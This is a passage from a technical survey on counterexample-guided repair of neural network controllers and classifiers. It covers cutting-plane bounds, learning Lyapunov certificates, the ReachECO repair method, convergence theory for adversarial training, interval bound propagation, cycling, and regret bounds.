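For p = 10 and R/r = 1,000, the bound is 150.6, so the verifier can reject at most 150 proposals and the loop stops within 151 rounds.

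The packing bound is much larger for the same problem. If some weights satisfy the property with margin m everywhere, and g changes by at most L per unit change in the weights, all weights within m/L of them are correct, so r can be m/L. With RL/m = 1,000 and ten weights, the packing bound is 2,001¹⁰, or about 10³³. The cutting-plane bound also grows slowly as the set of solutions shrinks. Halving r adds about 1.5 rounds per weight, whereas halving m multiplies the 1/m³ bound for convex repairs by eight. The removal step doesn't require a margin either, only that a ball of correct weights exists.

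Nobody knows r in advance, so an operator has to choose the smallest r worth searching for. In the example, if the verifier rejects 151 proposals, the loop can stop and report that the starting ball contains no ball of radius r whose weights are all correct. This is weaker than a proof of infeasibility, because correct weights may still exist in a region too thin to hold such a ball.

The method also doesn't guarantee an optimal repair when it terminates. It returns the first correct centre it finds, which rarely minimises J. If J is the squared distance from the original weights, the operator can centre the starting ball on those weights so that no proposal has a J above R². The operator can start with a small R and double it after each failed search.

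### Which repairs meet the convexity condition

The learner's bound on the number of rounds applies when repairing the last layer to satisfy linear properties, because each counterexample gives one linear inequality in the weights. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has 255 weights and biases. If the ball containing the search region has a radius R that is 1,000 times the radius r of a ball of valid repairs, the loop needs at most 3,841 rounds.

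When a repair can change all the weights, the correct repairs do not form a convex set. Consider the network a·ReLU(wx) + a′·ReLU(w′x), whose output at x = 1 must be at least 1. The weights (a, w, a′, w′) = (1, 1, 0, 0) satisfy this, and so do (0, 0, 1, 1), which swap the two hidden units. Halfway between them, all four weights are 1/2 and the output is only 1/2. Almost any network has such swaps. A flat cut through a rejected proposal can therefore discard correct repairs, so the volume argument no longer bounds the number of rounds.

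φ2 fails the condition even for the last layer, because the weights that satisfy at least one of its four linear inequalities do not form a convex set.

### Learning stability certificates

Control engineers have used cutting-plane learners to prove that a system settles at a target state. Such a proof can rest on a Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy: it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. A learner proposes a function, and a verifier looks for a state where it is not positive or does not fall. If the function has the form

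E(x) = c₁f₁(x) + … + c_pf_p(x)

with fixed f₁, …, f_p, then the requirements at any one state are linear in the coefficients c. The search is therefore a repair problem in which the certificate takes the place of the network and the condition on the weights holds automatically.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, search for a function and a controller together. At every state, at least one allowed control input must make E fall. This condition is again a choice between alternatives, which would destroy convexity. They avoid this by querying a demonstrator, an existing controller with no guarantees, for its input at the counterexample. The learner then requires E to fall under that input, which is a linear condition on c. A faulty demonstrator can make the search fail, but the verifier will still reject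 any wrong function.

One of their examples is a cart on a spring, with a rotating arm inside it that a controller uses to bring the cart to rest. The demonstrator plans 30 steps ahead and has to solve a nonlinear optimization problem every time it acts. Hundreds of simulations suggested that this worked but did not prove it. The learned function has ten coefficients, and at each state a formula gives an input that makes the function's value decrease, so the new controller needs less computation and is proven to stabilize the model.

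Their learner does not use the centre of gravity, which is hard to compute exactly in many dimensions. Even computing the volume of a polytope is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Instead, the learner fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside the remaining set and proposes its centre, which is a manageable convex problem. The volume of this ellipsoid falls to at most 8/9 of its previous value in each round. If the coefficients start between −Δ and Δ, and the loop gives up once the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius δ, it ends after at most

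p · ln(Δ/δ) / (−ln(8/9)) ≈ 8.49 · p · ln(Δ/δ)

rounds. For ten coefficients and Δ/δ = 1,000 that is about 590, nearly four times the bound for the centre of gravity. If the loop gives up, no combination of the chosen functions agrees with the demonstrator robustly, meaning that it would still agree after any change in the coefficients of size up to δ.

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) certifies systems controlled by a fixed ReLU network. The verifier is a mixed-integer program that finds the state with the worst violation. The learner proposes the analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of the distances to the constraints (or, for matrix constraints, a similar quantity). If the set of valid functions contains a ball of radius ε, the number of rounds is at most proportional to n³/ε²,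 where n is the number of state variables. This bound grows much faster than a logarithmic one as ε shrinks. If no valid function exists, Chen and colleagues do not guarantee termination, because the remaining set may keep shrinking without becoming empty. Stopping when the set's volume is small enough, as Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan do, handles this case.

In practice the loops were short. For a simple two-variable system with a network of three hidden layers of ten units, the search for a quadratic function took 10 rounds and 9.8 seconds of solver time. The resulting function covered a region scaled to 89% of the reference region. A richer class of functions with ten coefficients covered the whole reference region in 5 rounds, but took 51.4 seconds because each verifier run had to follow the system for two steps. For a pendulum next to an elastic wall, the search took 10 rounds with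 the quadratic class and 9 with the richer class.

A neural network can represent more certificates than a weighted sum of fixed functions, but the learner's optimization problem is then no longer convex. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) train such networks with a loop that also alternates between a learner and a verifier. Chen and colleagues point out that this loop is not guaranteed to terminate. A certificate that passes verification is equally reliable in both cases, so the choice is between a class of certificates that is more likely to contain a valid one and a search that is certain to end.

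### Splitting a nonconvex problem into convex ones

When a nonconvex condition consists of a few convex alternatives, a loop can keep its guarantee by trying each of them. Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples*, do this for Lyapunov functions that are the maximum of m linear pieces, applied to systems that switch between several linear modes. One of their example systems has no polynomial Lyapunov function but does have a piecewise linear one with four pieces.

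Suppose piece i is the largest at a counterexample x. In a correct function, either another piece is larger than piece i at x, or piece i is positive and falling there. This gives m alternatives, each linear in the coefficients. The algorithm builds a tree in which every counterexample creates one branch per alternative. Because the constraints along each branch are linear, a linear program can find the next candidate or show that the branch is empty.

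The first version of this search can run forever because a branch may keep shrinking without becoming empty. Berger and Sankaranarayanan prevent this by bounding the depth of the tree. Their learner chooses candidates using the cutting-plane argument and abandons a branch once the largest ball that fits inside the remaining set is too small. The search then ends either with a valid function or with the conclusion that no function is ε-robust, meaning that a slight change to the coefficients of any valid function that exists could make it invalid.

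The same tree would work for a last-layer repair of φ2. Each counterexample would create four branches, each requiring a different turn to score at least as high as "clear of conflict". With centres of gravity and R/r = 1,000, no path from root to leaf would have more than 3,840 counterexamples, but the tree could have up to 4³⁸⁴⁰ leaves. Berger and Sankaranarayanan prove that, for their own problem, deciding whether a suitable function exists is NP-hard even with two pieces, so an algorithm that is always fast is unlikely.

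### Repairing with a finite set of actions

Another way to guarantee termination is to allow only finitely many repairs. Kresse and colleagues do this with their cell-based controllers, where a repair can only assign some cells new actions from a finite list. The controllers are circuits of small lookup tables, which gradient descent can train. A repair adds an exact integer correction to the output in the chosen cells and leaves the controller unchanged elsewhere.

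Their method, ReachECO, deals with a difficulty that φ2 does not have. The property says that the system must never enter an unsafe state, and the mistake may come many steps before the accident. A car that is already too close and too fast will crash even if it brakes fully. ReachECO therefore searches backwards for the mistake:

1. Starting from all initial states, it follows boxes of states forward under the current controller. For each box it computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach by the next control step, and another that contains every state in between.
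2. If a box may lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action there that avoids it.
3. If it finds none, it goes back to the preceding box and looks for an action after which every possible next box still has a safe action. Each further step back requires a plan that is one step longer.
4. It stores all the safe plans it has found for a failure as one constraint, so that a later step can choose between them.
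5. A constraint solver assigns one action to each cell so that all stored constraints hold, preferring actions close to the original ones.
6. The forward pass resumes from the earliest step that the repair may have changed.

ReachECO also records boxes from which no listed action can prevent a failure, and later searches treat these as unsafe. If the reachable states stop spreading, the proof of safety covers all future time. Otherwise it covers the chosen number of steps, T.

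If two constraints require different actions in the same cell, ReachECO takes one of them further back in time, where other plans may be available. It may also drop an old constraint, but only in favour of a new one that starts at time zero. It never drops constraints that start at time zero.

### Why ReachECO terminates, and when it finds a repair

Dropping old counterexamples can make a repair loop cycle, so the termination proof depends on the rule for dropping them. With q cells and a actions on the list, there are at most (a + 1)^q controllers, because each cell can also keep its original action. Every failure produces a constraint that the current controller violates. Kresse and colleagues distinguish two cases:

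- If ReachECO drops nothing, the set of controllers that satisfy all stored constraints loses at least the current controller.
- If it drops an old constraint, it adds a new one that starts at time zero and that the current controller violates. The set of controllers that satisfy all the time-zero constraints therefore gets smaller.

The set for the time-zero constraints never grows, and whenever it stays the same, the set for all constraints shrinks. This can happen only finitely often. Each backward search also ends, because it can go back no further than time zero. The argument may have to restart when ReachECO marks a box as lost, but there are only finitely many such boxes. The proof assumes that the constraint solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists.

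ReachECO can terminate without finding a repair. A separate completeness theorem guarantees that it does not end with "unknown" if the backward search tries every action and some controller passes all of the method's own safety checks for T steps. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there may be too many actions, but it is enough for the search to try the actions that this safe controller would take.

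The verifier uses enlarged boxes instead of exact sets of states, so even exhaustive search is complete only relative to this abstraction. A safe controller can fail the checks because its boxes overlap an unsafe region that the system never enters. An "unknown" result therefore does not show whether a safe controller exists.

### Results on three control tasks

The first task is adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the vehicle ahead. Before repair, five trained controllers crashed in 12.2% to 33.4% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. When only collisions were specified as unsafe and full braking was the only repair allowed, this took 19 seconds on average and changed the output in 12.6% of states. When the states from which a crash was unavoidable were also specified, it took 2 seconds and changed the output in 8.2% of states. In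 that setting, the mean reward, which the controllers were trained to maximize, rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

For comparison, Kresse and colleagues also built ordinary repair loops, which retrained a controller on the failures that a verifier found. Given the same knowledge of unavoidable crashes, such a loop took 25 seconds for the cell-based controllers and changed the output in 96.9% of states. A similar loop for ReLU networks took 1,760 seconds and changed 47.8%. Both loops produced verified controllers, although neither was guaranteed to. On this task, ReachECO's advantage was mainly that it ran faster and changed the controllers less.

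The second task is docking a spacecraft, which has four state variables and took more than 850 time steps to verify. ReachECO certified all three controllers, in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third, which was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the initial region, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had certified the whole initial region of this benchmark, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger one. The comparison is not quite even, though, because they trained controllers of a kind that is easy to verify. A backup controller also suggested which action the search should try.

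In the third task, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. With eight steering actions on the list, those 39 cells alone allow 9³⁹ controllers, or about 10³⁷, so the counting argument is a poor guide to the running time. Some of the changed cells lie where the simulated car almost never went. These changes may prevent rare accidents that the simulations missed or only compensate for boxes that were too large, and Kresse and colleagues could not tell which.

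## Using gradient training as the repair step

Most repair tools don't solve the removal step exactly. They train the network by gradient descent on a cost that includes a penalty for every violated counterexample on the list, such as

F(θ) = J(θ) + λ · Σ max(0, −g(θ,xᵢ)).

Each violated counterexample moves the weights in the direction that raises its own g, while J keeps them near useful values. This works on networks far too large for an exact solver. But training ends when the gradient of F is close to zero or time runs out, and the network may still violate the property at some stored inputs. If it does, the termination results so far do not apply, because they all assume that the removal step eliminates every stored violation.

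### Why training may not clear the list

Counterexamples can pull the weights in opposite directions. Suppose a repair may change one weight θ, and two stored inputs require

A: |θ − 1| − 1 ≥ 0 and B: (θ − 1)/2 ≥ 0.

Any θ of 2 or more satisfies both A and B. But if training on the penalty starts with θ between 0 and 1, A pulls θ down twice as strongly as B pulls it up, so θ settles at 0, where B is still violated by 1/2. Increasing λ doesn't help because it strengthens both pulls equally. Restarting with θ above 1 does help, because training then ends at θ = 2.

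Training can also fail where g has zero gradient. In the one-weight example with unbounded inputs, g(θ,x) = max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) − 1. If x = 2 is on the list, g is −1 for every θ between 0 and 2, so its gradient is zero there. With J = (θ − 1)², the weight θ = 1 is then a local minimum of F for every λ. Gradient-based tools fail on the two-weight version from Boetius and colleagues because g is flat there too.

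For φ2, a free output bias prevents this kind of failure. Lowering the bias for "clear of conflict" always raises g at the same rate, so F is never flat while a stored input violates the property. A short calculation shows how large λ has to be when J is the squared distance from the original weights:

1. Let S be the sum of the violations on the list before training. F then starts at λS, and if training never increases F, J stays at or below λS. The bias therefore moves by at most √(λS).
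2. Suppose training ends at a point where F has zero slope and at least one stored input still violates φ2. The penalty's slope in the bias is at least λ, and J must balance it, so the bias has moved by at least λ/2.
3. Both can hold only if λ/2 ≤ √(λS), that is, if λ ≤ 4S.

Any λ above 4S therefore fixes every counterexample on the list, if training reaches a point of zero slope. With a single counterexample and a violation of 0.2, λ = 1 is enough. Training often stops before reaching such a point, so it is worth rechecking the network on each stored input before calling the verifier. This takes almost no time and keeps the verifier from returning the same input again.

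### Danskin's theorem

Adversarial training, the best-known way to make classifiers robust, does without a list. In each step it takes a batch of training inputs, searches near each one for the input with the highest loss, changes the weights slightly to lower the loss there, and then forgets the inputs it found. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), treat this as an approximate way to solve

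minimise over θ the average over i of max ℓ(θ,x) for x near xᵢ,

where ℓ is the loss. The inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient attack of perhaps ten or twenty small steps that moves the input back whenever it leaves the allowed neighbourhood.

The weight update uses the gradient of ℓ at the input that the search found, as if this were the gradient of the maximum. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which it is. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, states it for a maximum of losses; for the worst value V(θ) of a property it takes the following form. Suppose that X is closed and bounded, g is continuous, and the gradient of g in θ exists everywhere and is continuous in θ and x together. Then V changes in a direction d at the rate

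V′(θ; d) = min of d · ∇g(θ,x) over all worst inputs x.

If there is only one worst input, the gradient of V is the gradient of g at that input. If several inputs tie for worst, the gradients of g at all of them matter.

ReLU networks don't strictly meet the differentiability condition, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires a worst input. If the input is not a worst one, the computed direction can be zero, which stops training from making progress. PGD is not guaranteed to find a worst input, so, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training in practice.

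### One worst input is not enough

Madry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any one worst input, if it isn't zero, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) show in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false, and that the worst-case loss may rise however small the learning rate.

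Cevher, a co-author of that paper, illustrates the error with the maximum of θx over x from −1 to 1, which is |θ|. At θ = 0, every x attains the maximum. The gradient of θx with respect to θ is 1 at x = 1, so the corollary implies that |θ| falls as θ moves below zero. But |θ| is already at its minimum at θ = 0, so moving θ in either direction raises it.

The same thing can happen when a good direction exists. Take

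g(θ,x) = (2 − 3x)·θ₁ + (3x − 1)·θ₂ − 1 for x from 0 to 1,

starting from θ = (0, 0), where every input has g = −1. The gradient at x = 0 is (2, −1). A step of 0.1 along it raises g at x = 0 to −0.5 but lowers g at x = 1 to −1.4, so the worst violation grows. The gradient at x = 1 is (−1, 2) and causes the opposite problem. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), raises g at both ends, and following it to θ = (1, 1) repairs the network.

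Training tends to produce exact ties, because raising g at the worst input works until another input is equally bad. After that, raising g at one of them can lower it at the other.

Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for several bad inputs and combines their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the combination as a weighted average with optimized weights. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, the method raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable than ordinary PGD training. Ordinary PGD training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalization, a common rescaling step between layers, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. Cevher says the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

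Part of the reason may be that a step can make V worse and still bring the weights closer to a correct repair. In the example above, (1, 1) is a correct repair at a squared distance of 2 from the start, and the step along (2, −1) to (0.2, −0.1) reduces that squared distance to 1.85. If g is concave in the weights, as in last-layer repairs of linear properties, a small enough step along the gradient at any counterexample brings the weights closer to every correct repair. This argument fails if a repair changes all the weights, although it may still hold roughly over short distances.

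### What the convergence theorems promise

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, ask how accurate the inner search has to be. They measure the quality of an input x̂ that the search returns by

c(x̂) = max of (x − x̂) · ∇ₓℓ(θ,x̂) over all allowed x,

which is the largest rise in loss that the gradient at x̂ predicts within the neighbourhood. It is zero if the gradient vanishes or if x̂ already sits in the best corner.

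Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The gradients of the loss change smoothly with the weights and the inputs.
- Within each neighbourhood the loss is strongly concave in the input, with constant μ > 0, so it has a single peak.
- The noise from using batches has variance at most σ².
- Every search ends with c(x̂) ≤ δ.

Then, with a suitable step size, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss over T steps is at most

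4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2K²δ/μ.

Here L is a smoothness constant, Δ is the amount by which the starting loss exceeds the minimum, and K measures how quickly the weight gradient changes with the input. Longer training shrinks only the first term. For example, with K = 10, μ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 2, so training cannot lower the bound below 2.

A small gradient only means that training has nearly stopped making progress, which can happen at a poor local optimum. The concavity assumption is a bigger problem, because cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) is a convex function of the input on each linear region of a ReLU network, and a function can't be both convex and strongly concave on the same region. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore never covers a ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by its link to distributionally robust optimization.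 Without the assumption, c(x̂) = 0 doesn't rule out a nearby counterexample, since it also holds wherever the loss is flat around x̂.

The measure is still useful in experiments. Wang and colleagues found that very accurate searches early in training didn't help and could reduce the final robustness, so they start with weak attacks and tighten δ as training proceeds. A large CIFAR-10 network trained this way classified 48.7% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for standard adversarial training. This suggests starting a repair loop with a quick falsifier and using a more careful search later. Such training is still far from a proof, because on more than half of the images either the attack succeeded or the network was already wrong.

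*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) proves a similar theorem for an attack that runs for a fixed number of steps. The theorem's bound also contains a term for the attack's remaining error.

A different line of work shows that training reaches a low loss, and not just a small gradient, if the network is wide enough. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with H layers of m units each and random starting weights. Training keeps the weights within a small region around the start, whose size depends on a number R. With high probability, the best network found during training has an average loss, under the attack used in training, of at most

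(the lowest worst-case loss within the region) + ε.

This takes on the order of R²H²/ε² steps, and the width m must be at least on the order of R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷. The result holds for any attack. The proof works because a very wide network is almost linear in its weights near the starting point, which makes the problem nearly convex.

If we ignore the constants and set R = 1, ε = 0.1 and H = 6, as in an ACAS Xu network, the required width is about 3 × 10¹⁹ units per layer, whereas the real networks have 50. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, Gao and colleagues need only a width of order R⁴/ε² and no restriction to a region. They also show that a network with a low worst-case loss exists near the starting point, under an assumption about what such networks can represent, but the required R can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*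 (2020) extends the analysis to ReLU networks, also without the restriction to a region.

Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that their guarantee covers only the attack used in training. This may guarantee very little. For example, an attack that returns every training input unchanged satisfies the theorem's conditions, but the theorem then shows only that ordinary training reaches a low loss on unmodified training inputs. The theorem also assumes random starting weights, whereas a repair starts from a trained network whose behaviour the operator wants to keep.

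They also prove that robustness takes more capacity. To fit any n well-separated points with d inputs each, and a neighbourhood of each point, a class of networks needs a capacity (measured by VC dimension) on the order of n·d. Fitting the points alone takes at most about n·log n. A network large enough for its original task may therefore be too small for the property.

### From a small average loss to a proof

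Counterexamples can remain even when the average loss is very small. For example, if the loss is max(0, −g) and only one of 1,000 inputs is a counterexample, with a violation of 1, the average loss is 0.001.

Cross-entropy is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the right class. On a misclassified input, q is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averaged over n neighbourhoods is below 0.69/n, then none of them contains an error. With 50,000 training images, this threshold is 0.000014, and setting ε to it makes the factor 1/ε⁷ in Gao and colleagues' width about 10³⁴.

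This reasoning depends on finding the true maximum of the loss in each neighbourhood, which an attack may miss. It also applies only inside the neighbourhoods, while φ2 has to hold on a whole box, including inputs far from any training example.

Searching for the highest loss can even cause an attack to miss violations. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) propose that the attacker and the learner should optimize different quantities. Cevher's lecture shows why with an example that has four classes, where the right answer is "dog". One altered image gets probabilities of 0.49 for "dog" and 0.51 for "cat", so it is misclassified with a loss of 0.71. Another gets 0.26 for "dog" and at most 0.25 for each of the others, so it is classified correctly with a loss of 1.35. An attack that maximizes the loss picks the second image and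 misses the first, which is the counterexample.

Their alternative maximises each wrong class's score minus the right class's score and keeps the most successful result. This is the same as minimising g, which a repair loop should do anyway. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 results, a standard network's accuracy under a ten-step attack dropped from 46.7% at its best to 39.9% by the end of training. With the new attack, it dropped from 45.7% to 45.4%.

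### Training on interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces the attack with a calculation that can't miss a counterexample. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes limits for every unit, layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. For a ReLU, the calculation applies the function to both limits. The result is a lower bound G(θ) on V(θ). If training raises G(θ) to zero or more on a box that contains X, the calculation used in training also proves that the property holds on all of X, apart from rounding errors.

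The limits are often far too loose because the calculation treats units as if they varied independently. Take the two-bias network net(x) = 2·ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(x) + c with x from 0 to 1. Its smallest repair, measured by the sum of squared changes to the biases, moved b from −0.5 to −0.45 and c from 0.4 to 0.45, a sum of 0.005. In the repaired network, the first ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.55 and the second from 0 to 1, so the lower limit for the output is 0 − 1 + 0.45 = −0.55, although the true minimum is 0. The smallest change to the original biases that brings the limit itself up to zero is raising c to 1, which gives a sum of 0.36, 72 times as large. A complete verifier would have accepted the smaller repair, which this weak one can't certify.

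*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) gives the first convergence analysis of such training. Guaranteeing convergence requires additional conditions on the perturbation, meaning the input changes the network must withstand. Some such condition seems unavoidable, since wide input intervals produce wide output bounds even when the network is correct. Gao and colleagues say their analysis also extends to training with certified bounds. In both cases, the loss covers boxes around training examples. For a property like φ2, one would have to divide X into small boxes and train on all of them. With five inputs, dividing each range into 100 parts already gives 10¹⁰ boxes.

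### Cycling

A loop that forgets counterexamples can go round in circles even if every removal step is exact. Consider

net(x) = θ₁·(1 − x) + θ₂·x − 1, with net(x) ≥ 0 required for x from 0 to 1 and J = θ₁² + θ₂².

Suppose the loop keeps only the newest counterexample and solves for the weights from scratch each time. For x = 0, the weights that minimize the objective are (1, 0), whose worst input is x = 1. For x = 1, they are (0, 1), whose worst input is x = 0, so the loop alternates between the two sets of weights forever. If it keeps both inputs, it finds (1, 1), which is correct. It also finds (1, 1) if it keeps only the newest input but makes the smallest change to the current weights that fixes that input.

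Adversarial training can fail in the same way. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* studies a linear classifier whose inputs include robust features, which an attacker can't reverse, and non-robust ones, which it can. If the attacker and the learner take turns giving their best response to each other, the process may never converge. The game still has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium (a pair of fixed choices where neither side gains by changing only its own), and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust. Experiments confirmed both results.

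A small example with the same elements shows how this happens. The label y is 1 or −1, the robust feature is 2y, and the non-robust feature is 0.5y. The attacker can shift each feature by up to 1. The learner gives them weights v and w, and minimizes v² + w² while keeping y times the score at least 1. If w is positive, the attacker changes the non-robust feature to −0.5y, and the learner's best response is (v, w) = (0.8, −0.4). Now w is negative, so the attacker changes the feature to 1.5y, and the best response is about (0.31, 0.46). Since w is positive again, the attacker returns to the first attack. A learner that must withstand both attacks at once chooses (1, 0), which ignores the non-robust feature and is robust.

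Cycles can also arise when the inner search is too short. Let g(θ,x) = θx for x from −1 to 1, so that only θ = 0 is correct. Suppose the attacker only moves its previous input by one gradient step of size 0.1, and the learner moves θ by a step of the same size. Unless the pair (θ, x) starts at (0, 0), it circles that point, and θ ends up swinging between about −1.1 and 1.1. If the attacker instead finds the worst input each time, θ comes within 0.1 of zero and stays in that range, but it doesn't settle because the steps have a fixed size.

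### When it is safe to drop counterexamples

Long lists of counterexamples slow down the removal step, so it helps to shorten them. A counterexample can always be dropped from the list if the others imply it for all weights. In the creeping-weight example, g = θ − x, so the largest stored x makes the others redundant. If g is linear in x, any input between two stored inputs is redundant too.

Schmid and Poursanidis's theorem also shows that, for convex repairs with a margin, the loop can drop inputs that the current weights satisfy with slack, because these inputs do not affect the minimiser.

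Without convexity, the same rule can cause a cycle. Take A and B from the start of this section, add a third input C that requires |θ − 2| − 0.5 ≥ 0, and let J = (θ − 0.5)².

| Stored inputs | Best θ | Cost | Violated | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 2.25 | C | B |
| A, C | 0 | 0.25 | B | C |
| A, B | 2 | 2.25 | C | B |

With all three inputs on the list, the loop finds θ = 2.5, which is correct and costs 4.

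The fall in cost from 2.25 to 0.25 reveals the cycle, since the minimum cost can't fall while the list only grows. For exact removal steps, this suggests dropping inputs only when the cost is at least a fixed amount η above its value at the last drop. The cost never exceeds J*, so if a repair exists, inputs can be dropped only finitely many times. After the last drop, the loop keeps every input, and the earlier guarantees apply again.

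Gradient training doesn't find the minimum cost, so it can't use this rule. It can instead drop inputs on a schedule with growing gaps, for instance after 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. With a margin and bounded weights, the packing bound limits how many rounds the loop can run without a drop. Once a gap is longer than this limit, the loop must stop within it if training reaches the margin at every input still on the list. In practice, the gap only has to be as long as the number of rounds the loop actually needs.

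Some loops can be guaranteed to stop even if each removal step uses only the newest counterexample. Suppose that for every input the weights with g ≥ m form a convex set, and that each removal step makes the smallest change to the current weights that achieves g ≥ m at the new counterexample. Let θ* be weights with margin m everywhere, at distance D from the starting weights, and let g change by at most L per unit change in the weights. Each step then moves the weights by more than m/L, because g rises from below 0 to m. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set that contains θ* also reduces the squared distance to θ* by at least the square of the step's length. The loop therefore makes fewer than (DL/m)² removal steps, whatever counterexamples the verifier returns. With D = 1, L = 10 and m = 0.1, this bound is 10,000, regardless of the number of weights. The accepted network may not be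 the repair that changes the original weights least. Regret analysis gives the same kind of bound and also covers learners that take plain gradient steps.

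## Treating repair as a repeated game with a regret bound

Online learning studies a learner that has to choose before it sees each loss, even if an opponent picks the losses. Repair fits this pattern. In round t the learner plays weights θ_t, the verifier answers with a worst input x_t, and the loss is

ℓ_t(θ_t) = −g(θ_t,x_t),

which is the violation at that input. The learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights in hindsight:

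Regret_T = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_t(θ).

### From regret to violations

Suppose some allowed weights θ* satisfy the property.

1. In every round ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ 0, because θ* passes at x_t. The best fixed weights therefore have a total loss of at most zero.
2. So the learner's total loss is at most Regret_T.
3. Since x_t is a worst input for θ_t, the loss in round t is the worst violation of that network. The average worst violation over T rounds is therefore at most Regret_T/T.

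At least one of the T networks does no worse than this average. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loop eventually gets below any tolerance.

Gradient descent achieves this when the loss is convex in θ, as in last-layer repairs of linear properties. Each round moves the weights by η times the gradient of g at x_t. If no gradient is longer than G, convexity gives

‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η·(ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*)) + η²G².

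A large loss thus brings the weights closer to θ*, apart from the small last term. Adding up T rounds, with D for the distance from the starting weights to θ*, gives

Σ (ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*)) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

The step size η = D/(G√T) makes the right-hand side DG√T, so the average worst violation is at most DG/√T.

The number of weights does not appear in this bound, whereas cutting-plane bounds grow with it. But the bound grows quickly as the accuracy target tightens. With D = 10, G = 1 and a target of 0.01, the bound is a million rounds. At 39 minutes per search, the average for Reluplex on φ2, that many rounds would take about 74 years.

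The bound proves that repair terminates if some θ* satisfies the property with margin m everywhere. In that case, ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ −m in every round, while every counterexample gives the learner a positive loss. Setting η = m/G² in the inequality above then shows that repair with plain gradient steps produces fewer than (DG/m)² counterexamples, the same kind of bound as in the previous section.

### Averaging the weights

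In the convex case, the average of the weights over all rounds can be correct even if the network fails in every round. In the earlier example g(θ,x) = θx, the correct weight is 0. With fixed steps of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.05 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 and never reaches 0, but its average over any even number of rounds is 0.

For the general argument, let θ̄ be the average of θ₁ to θ_T. By convexity, the loss of θ̄ at any input x is at most the average loss of the θ_t at x. This average is at most the average of each θ_t's loss at its own worst input, which is at most Regret_T/T. So θ̄ violates the property by at most Regret_T/T at any input.

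If the verifier always returns a worst input, the network from the best single round has the same guarantee, so the loop can keep that network. Averaging is more useful when nobody computes worst inputs. Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014) use it this way in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, with the two roles reversed. In repair terms, each round of their first method moves the input a small gradient step towards a larger violation. A solver then finds weights that pass at that input to within ε. If there are none, the specification is infeasible. Otherwise, the average of the weights after D²G²/ε² rounds violates the property by at most 2ε on all of X.

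Here D is the diameter of X, and G bounds the gradient of g with respect to the input. With five input variables scaled from 0 to 1, G = 1 and ε = 0.01, the method makes 50,000 solver calls. Each call handles only one input point, so the problems don't grow. The method also requires g to be convex in x, so it applies to little beyond linear models.

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, show that several methods for convex problems are versions of the same game:

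| Method | How it chooses the weights | How it chooses the input |
|---|---|---|
| Mutapcic and Boyd, and the ordinary repair loop | solve for the whole list | worst for the current weights |
| Ben-Tal and colleagues | solve for the current input | gradient step |
| Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, first variant | gradient step | worst for the current weights |
| Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, second variant | gradient step | gradient step |

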